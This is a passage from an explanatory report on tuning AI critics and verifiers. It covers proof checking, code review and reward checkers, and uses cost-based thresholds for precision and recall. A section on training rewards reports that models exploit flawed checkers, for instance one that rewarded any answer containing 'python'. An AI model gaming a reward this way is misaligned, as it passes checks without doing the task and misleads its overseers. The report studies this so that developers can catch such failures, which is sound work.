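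Huang and colleagues found progressive verification the most accurate and efficient of the three versions. On GPT-5-mini, simple and progressive verification also improved results more efficiently than giving the model a longer chain of reasoning. Their main score was the harmonic mean of the share of flawed proofs rejected and the share of correct proofs accepted. That score can rise when an overly lenient verifier becomes stricter, so a higher score alone does not show a better trade-off between the two.

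They also tried a majority vote over repeated checks, but adding more checks barely changed the score. They argue that the verifier is unlikely to notice an error on any one check, and that a majority vote does not amplify these rare detections. The score would also stay flat if the verifier mostly repeated its own verdicts.

### Were the false alarms really false?

Some of the extra rejections may have been correct. Huang and colleagues inspected proofs that progressive verification had rejected but the answer key listed as correct. They sorted the verifier's objections into critical errors that the graders had missed, minor errors and unfounded criticisms.

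| Verifier | Cases inspected | Critical errors | Minor errors | Unfounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 10 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 20 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 20 | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 20 | 1 | 1 | 18 |

Only 4 of the 20 inspected GPT-5-mini objections were unfounded. If the same share held for all its apparent false positives, GPT-5-mini would have rejected about 3% of the supposedly correct proofs without good reason, rather than 15.0%. But the samples are small, and the researchers checked only rejections made by progressive verification. Some of the proofs that a single check appeared to reject wrongly may also contain real errors, so the corrected figures cannot show how much the trade-off improved.

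The result for Qwen3-30B-A3B suggests that the union rule is risky with a weak critic. In 18 of the 20 cases, the model had misunderstood the problem or made an unwarranted judgement. Further checks would give such a model more chances to reject a sound proof.

Stricter checking also helped a model write proofs. Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote solutions to the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and revised them when the verifier found errors. It scored 13 of 42 points without verification, 17 with twelve simple checks and 22 with progressive checks. The progressive version used about 985,000 tokens, compared with 1.31 million for simple checks and 129,000 for no verification. The test covered only these six problems, and the score on one of them fell from 6 to 4 with either kind of checking.

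### Splitting a proof into self-contained blocks

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, rewrite a proof before checking it. The new version stays in ordinary mathematical language but divides the argument into blocks, each with its own premises, conclusion and proof. Their method works as follows:

1. A language model rewrites the proof as blocks.
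2. The model can compare the blocks with the original proof and correct any that have changed its meaning.
3. The model checks each block separately, assuming that the earlier results it uses are true.
4. A *calibrator*, which is another call to the model, reviews the reported errors and decides which ones count.
5. The program repeats the process *k* times and keeps an error if any run reports it.

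A flawed solution to a 2024 IMO problem showed early on that a set could not contain both a number *d* and its negative. A later lemma used this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of the set had the same sign. That does not follow, because the set {1, −2} meets the first condition but contains both a positive and a negative number. The lemma's block stated the earlier result beside the new argument, so the verifier could spot the mismatch without rereading the whole proof.

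The method is designed to keep the input for each check short, because language models often perform worse on long inputs. The input consists of the block, the premises it inherits and the statements of the results it uses. If no block is longer than *L* characters and no block is nested more than *D* levels deep, the input for one check is at most about *L*(*L* + *D* + 1) characters. This limit does not depend on the number of blocks, but more blocks require more checks, so the total computation still depends on the proof's length.

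Barkallah and colleagues compared the block method with direct checking, in which a model reads the original proof. They ran each up to eight times and kept every error that any run reported. Recall tended to rise with the number of runs while precision fell, so extra runs moved each method along its precision-recall frontier. The block method generally had higher precision than direct checking at the same recall, which puts its frontier further out.

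On Hard2Verify, a set of 200 AI-written competition proofs with a label for every step, both methods found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but the block method wrongly flagged 28% fewer steps per proof than the other method. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini. When scored on whole proofs instead of steps, the block method had higher recall, but its precision was not always better.

A harder test used 100 mathematics papers whose authors had later disclosed a total of 109 errors. After eight runs, each method still missed roughly 40% of the errors, although the block method found more and raised fewer complaints that matched no disclosed error. Some of those complaints may have been correct, because the answer key included only disclosed errors. The block method kept its advantage with smaller and larger versions of GPT-5.4 on 35 of the papers.

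The most detailed answer key came from mathematicians who had refereed AI-written proofs of research problems. The test had only 16 proofs, with 24 known errors. In a single run, the block method found 66% of the errors at 77% precision and direct checking found 54% at 76%, a difference of about three errors. With more runs, the block method found 71% of the errors, while direct checking found almost no more and lost precision. Both methods used GPT-5.5, and the block method reused a single rewritten proof in every run to save money.

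### Which parts of the block method mattered

Comparing the methods by number of runs favours the block method, because each of its runs calls the model many more times. Proofs in Hard2Verify averaged about ten blocks, and the method also calls the model for rewriting and calibration. To see whether the extra calls explained the gain, Barkallah and colleagues changed or removed parts of the method.

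| Change to the method | Result on Hard2Verify |
|---|---|
| No comparison with the original proof | Slightly worse than the full method, but about a quarter cheaper |
| Rewritten proof checked in one call | Better than direct checking, worse than the full method |
| No judgement by the calibrator | Worse than direct checking |
| Original steps checked separately, with the whole proof visible | Higher precision but much lower recall |
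| Original steps checked separately, without the rest of the proof | Lower precision and recall than with the whole proof visible |

Checking the original steps separately used about as many calls as checking the blocks, but it needed six runs, or about 56 calls, to reach the recall of a single direct check. Extra calls therefore do not explain the block method's advantage. Rewriting the proof helped even when the model checked it all at once, probably because the premises and conclusions were easier to compare.

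The calibrator was just as important. Without it, the program accepted every error reported for a block, including minor objections and problems that the rewriting had introduced, and the method performed worse than reading the original proof directly. The calibrator had access to the original steps and could add errors that the block checks had missed, so part of its benefit came from another reading of the proof.

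## How should the number of flagged problems be set?

The best setting depends on how much the user gains from seeing a real flaw and loses from seeing a fabricated one. Suppose that showing a real flaw is worth *B*, showing a fabricated one costs *C*, and a claim has probability *p* of being real. Showing the claim gains *pB* on average and loses (1 − *p*)*C*, so the critic should show it when *pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*. This rearranges to

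*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If flagging a real flaw saves a programmer 30 minutes and flagging a fabricated one wastes 5, a claim is worth showing when its chance of being real is above 5/35, or 14%. If flagging a real flaw saves 5 minutes and flagging a fabricated one wastes 30, the threshold rises to 30/35, or 86%. A claim with a 50% chance of being real is worth showing in the first case but not in the second.

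Trębacz and colleagues use a similar rule for OpenAI's code reviewer, with a separate term for the time a person spends checking a claim. The programmer spends that time whether or not the claim is true, so *B* is the value of the flaw minus the checking time, and *C* is the damage from a false alarm plus the checking time. If the checking time outweighs the value of the flaw, as it does for many nitpicks, *B* is negative and the critic should not show the claim even if it is certainly true.

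A developer comparing two settings should apply the threshold to the claims that the looser setting adds. The table gives invented results for four settings, with the net benefit in minutes.

| Setting | Real flaws | Fabricated flaws | Precision | Net benefit, *B* = 30, *C* = 5 | Net benefit, *B* = 5, *C* = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 40 | 5 | 89% | 1,175 | **50** |
| Medium | 60 | 30 | 67% | 1,650 | −600 |
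| Loose | 75 | 90 | 45% | **1,800** | −2,325 |
| Exhaustive | 80 | 200 | 29% | 1,400 | −5,600 |

The exhaustive setting's overall precision is 29%, well above the 14% threshold. But only 5 of the 115 claims it adds to those from the loose setting are real (about 4%), which is below the threshold, so the extra claims are not worth showing.

Some kinds of claim may also deserve more caution. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI reviewers on scientific papers without inserted errors. A panel judged that 67% of the leading systems' mathematical objections to machine-learning papers were clearly false, as were 30% of those to astrophysics papers and 3% of general objections. If *B* and *C* were equal, the threshold would be 50%, and a developer might withhold the mathematical objections to machine-learning papers but keep the others. On papers with known errors, more of the objections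 would probably be real.

### When a person can reject false claims

A person who can quickly dismiss a false claim loses little by reading it, which favours flagging more problems. In *Multimodal Judges Flag, Humans Decide* (2026), five reviewers of AI-generated video advertisements rejected 153 of the 187 flags raised by an AI pronunciation judge. The median review took 4.1 minutes with the AI judges' findings on screen and 2.9 minutes without them.

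A fabricated flaw wastes more time if the reader might believe it. Suppose checking a claim takes 5 minutes, and a fabricated flaw misleads the programmer 20% of the time, wasting another hour. *C* is then 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 17 minutes. With *B* still at 30 minutes, the threshold rises from 14% to 36%.

People often fail to spot false claims. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) tested 86 Python programmers on AI-written statements about how code behaves. The programmers judged 74% of correct statements accurately but only 49% of incorrect ones, with similar confidence in both. Poor explanations could lower their accuracy while making them more confident. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI judgements about teaching videos, experts caught 51% of planted false positives and wrongly disagreed with 10% of correct judgements.

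How the claim is presented also matters. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) asked people to check facts in AI-written sentences with different kinds of help from an AI fact-checker. They focused on the 280 sentences the fact-checker was least confident about. When its verdict was wrong, people who saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than people without help. People who saw only its search results and quoted evidence were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. When the verdict was right, seeing only the search results and evidence raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%.

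These people were judging facts rather than critiques, but a critic could similarly show the relevant line of code or a failing input without giving a confident verdict. If that made false claims easier to reject, *C* would fall and the developer could allow a longer list.

An AI judge also needs protection from misleading critiques. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that even a weak, hedged hint could overturn a judge's correct verdict, and that hints suggesting a serious fault did more harm than hints suggesting leniency. Some hints also corrected wrong verdicts, so hiding every critique from the judge would lose useful information.

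The rule treats each claim separately, but a reader who sees many false claims may stop reading the critic's output. Trębacz and colleagues therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in exchange for fewer false alarms. Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.44 likes for every dislike in a public trial of OpenAIReview, a University of Chicago tool for reviewing papers. Most complaints were about false positives and nitpicks.

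### When the critic supplies a reward

In automated training, a program may reward a model's answer if the critic finds no flaw in it. Nobody reads the critique, so a fabricated flaw wastes no reader's time, but it makes the program withhold the reward from a sound answer. If the critic misses a real flaw, the program rewards a bad answer.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed how such errors affect a common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several answers to the same question. Their theory depends on *J*, the share of good answers rewarded minus the share of bad answers rewarded. If a critic has recall *r* and false-positive rate *f*, it rewards 1 − *f* of the good answers and 1 − *r* of the bad ones, so

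*J* = (1 − *f*) − (1 − *r*) = *r* − *f*.

The theory predicts that when *J* is above zero, the model improves and errors only slow it down. At zero, it learns nothing, and below zero it gets worse. Experiments on Python programming agreed with this. A critic that flags every answer has 100% recall, but its *J* is zero.

A critic with 70% recall and a 12.5% false-positive rate has a *J* of 0.575. Moving it to 80% and 25% only lowers *J* to 0.55. But missed flaws seem to do more damage than fabricated ones when *J* is the same. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, cites a result from Rad and colleagues in which *J* was 0.3. The trained model scored 16.0 when most errors were rejections of correct answers and 14.6 when most were rewards for wrong ones, compared with 20.8 without errors. OpenAI's training checks also favour recall, and Trębacz and colleagues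 consider some over-sensitivity acceptable there.

Errors that the model can exploit are much more dangerous. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python". Accuracy on arithmetic problems ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% when the checker made no errors.

A low initial error rate gives little protection. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) trained models with a checker that accepted wrong numbers close to the right one. Accepting wrong numbers only above or only below the right one halved the accepted range and lowered the initial error rate, but led to worse results. Developers should therefore look for flaws that the critic misses every time, and check what the model learns during training.

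### When a critic can block work

A gate stops work automatically when the critic reports a serious flaw. A false alarm can delay a release or make a programmer change sound code, so a gate usually needs a higher threshold than a list of suggestions. But if the next step is irreversible, a missed flaw may do enough harm to justify a low threshold. For example, with *B* at 600 minutes and *C* at 30, the threshold is only about 5%.

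The right number of flags also depends on how rare flaws are. After eight readings, Dong's main auditor had 30.0% recall and a 16.0% false-positive rate. If 50 of 1,000 programs were defective, a gate with those rates would stop 15 defective programs and 152 correct ones. It would be worth using only if the benefit of catching one defect exceeded the harm of about ten false blocks.

The system Dong tested can send an unconfirmed "blocker" finding to a person instead of stopping the work, which makes a lower threshold more practical. Jain and colleagues' results support dividing the work this way. Their AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time on its own. Accuracy rose to 89.3% when people decided cases where its confidence was 62% or lower, and to 91.3% when those people also saw its evidence.

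An automatic gate that follows the critic's verdict can also miss flaws that the critic has found. In the code-review study by Shen and colleagues, Claude Haiku at its high effort setting accepted 28 wrong patches, but 16 of those reviews named the defect. A person reading those 16 reviews could have acted on the defects, but an automatic gate would have let the patches through.

### Why the best balance for training data is unknown

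*B* and *C* are harder to estimate when people use critiques to label training data, as in RLHF, because the two values then depend on how each claim changes the model trained on those labels. A fabricated flaw does little harm if the rater rejects it. If raters accept unrelated fabrications, the errors may partly cancel out. But if the critic keeps inventing the same flaw and raters accept it, the model may learn to avoid something harmless.

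McAleese and colleagues could adjust CriticGPT's balance with the length modifier, but they did not know which balance would help raters most. They write that an ideal experiment would collect a separate set of RLHF data at each setting, but they considered this "prohibitively expensive". For example, if four settings each required 1,000 critiques and each critique took a contractor 50 minutes, the work would take about 3,300 hours before any training began.

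They instead assumed that helping contractors catch more bugs would produce a better model. They acknowledge this could be wrong, because critics might introduce consistent new biases into the labels.

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared these settings using human raters and then measured the trained models. The closest evidence comes from automatic rewards. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python problems, deliberately corrupted some of the test results used as rewards, and scored the trained models with the correct tests.

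The pattern of errors mattered as well as their number:

- When they reversed the results for all answers to a randomly chosen 20% of problems, the average score stayed within 1 point of the 89.0% achieved without errors. The 95% interval for the difference ran from −2.9 to +1.8 points.
- When they reversed results for a random 10% of individual answers, the best score fell from 90.0% to 86.4%.
- When an AI model predicted the test results, the best score was 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. Each figure comes from a single run.

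Reversing the results for a whole problem pushes the model in exactly the wrong direction on that problem. If this happens 20% of the time, the average push towards better answers keeps 60% of its strength (80% minus 20%). Errors in individual answers can also distort the comparison between answers to the same problem.

Plesner and colleagues also tried different rates for the two kinds of error, but warn that the results do not show whether training should generally favour precision or recall. The artificial errors changed each time the model saw a problem, whereas a real critic may repeat the same mistake.

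Smaller experiments with human raters could use deliberately damaged critiques. *Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) describes how a language model can make these for video captions by taking an accurate human critique and either adding false information or removing some of the errors it identified. Researchers could give raters each version, train models on the resulting labels, and compare the models. This would separate the effects of fabricated and missed flaws. However, artificial fabrications may be easier to spot than those a critic produces itself.

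### How to tune a critic

For uses in which the developer can estimate the costs, tuning can follow these steps:

1. Collect items with known flaws and items that people have checked and found sound. Both should resemble the work that the critic will review.
2. Run the critic at several settings, such as different prompts, confidence thresholds or vote requirements.
3. Plot recall against the false-positive rate, and count the real and fabricated claims at each setting.
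4. Estimate *B*, *C* and the share of flawed items in everyday use, then choose the setting with the highest net benefit.
5. Confirm the result on new items.
6. Repeat the test after changing the model, the prompt or the task.

The developer needs enough sound items to measure the false-positive rate reliably. If the critic flags none of 60 sound items, its true false-positive rate could still be about 5%.

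The best setting can depend on the share of flawed items. Suppose one setting has 70% recall and a 12.5% false-positive rate, and another has 80% and 25%. The table shows the net benefit per 100 answers, with *B* at 30 minutes, *C* at 5 minutes and at most one flag per answer.

| Flawed answers in 100 | 70% recall, 12.5% false positives | 80% recall, 25% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 370 minutes | **380 minutes** |
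| 5 | **46 minutes** | 1 minute |

The looser setting is slightly better when 20 answers are flawed but almost worthless when only 5 are. A developer who must meet a fixed precision target can use a threshold with a statistical guarantee instead of this calculation.

Measuring the chosen setting's recall accurately requires new items, because it may have scored highest by chance. Suppose that ten settings are equally good and each recall measurement has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 4 points. On average, the highest measured recall will be about 6 points too high.

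The critic may also need retuning when the model that writes the answers improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a checker whose recall on wrong answers fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. The readers' experience matters too. When Jain and colleagues repeated their study after the raters had gained experience, showing evidence no longer helped, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence lowered accuracy.

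### When to stop paying for more samples

Repeated runs usually bring diminishing returns. Another sample is worth buying if

extra real flaws × *B* − extra fabricated flaws × *C* > the cost of the sample.

In Dong's test on short Python programs, the eighth reading raised recall by 1.93 points and the false-positive rate by about 1.1 points. Suppose 500 of 1,000 programs are defective, *B* is 30 minutes and *C* is 5 minutes. The eighth reading would catch about 10 more defective programs and wrongly flag about 5 or 6 more correct ones, for a net saving of about 262 minutes. If staff time costs $1 a minute, a developer should pay no more than about 26 cents for the eighth reading of each program.

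If only 100 of the programs were defective, the same reading would catch about 2 more and wrongly flag about 10 more. The net saving would fall to about 8 minutes, so a reading would have to cost less than 1 cent to be worthwhile.

The developer could also spend the money on a longer single review. Trębacz and colleagues found that OpenAI's reviewer caught a large share of known serious bugs with little computation, and that extra computation mostly reduced false alarms. The test covered only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not measure how well the reviewer found new ones.

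However, more effort does not always help. Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 20 of 50 wrong patches at medium effort and 19 at high effort. These counts exclude five other patches that Shen and colleagues had identified as wrong by reading the code.

A second model may find flaws that rerunning the first would miss. Nguyen and colleagues inserted errors into scientific papers and found that the best model caught 71.6% of them, while six models together caught 83.3%. To decide whether the other five models are worth running, a developer would also need to count the fabricated flaws they add.
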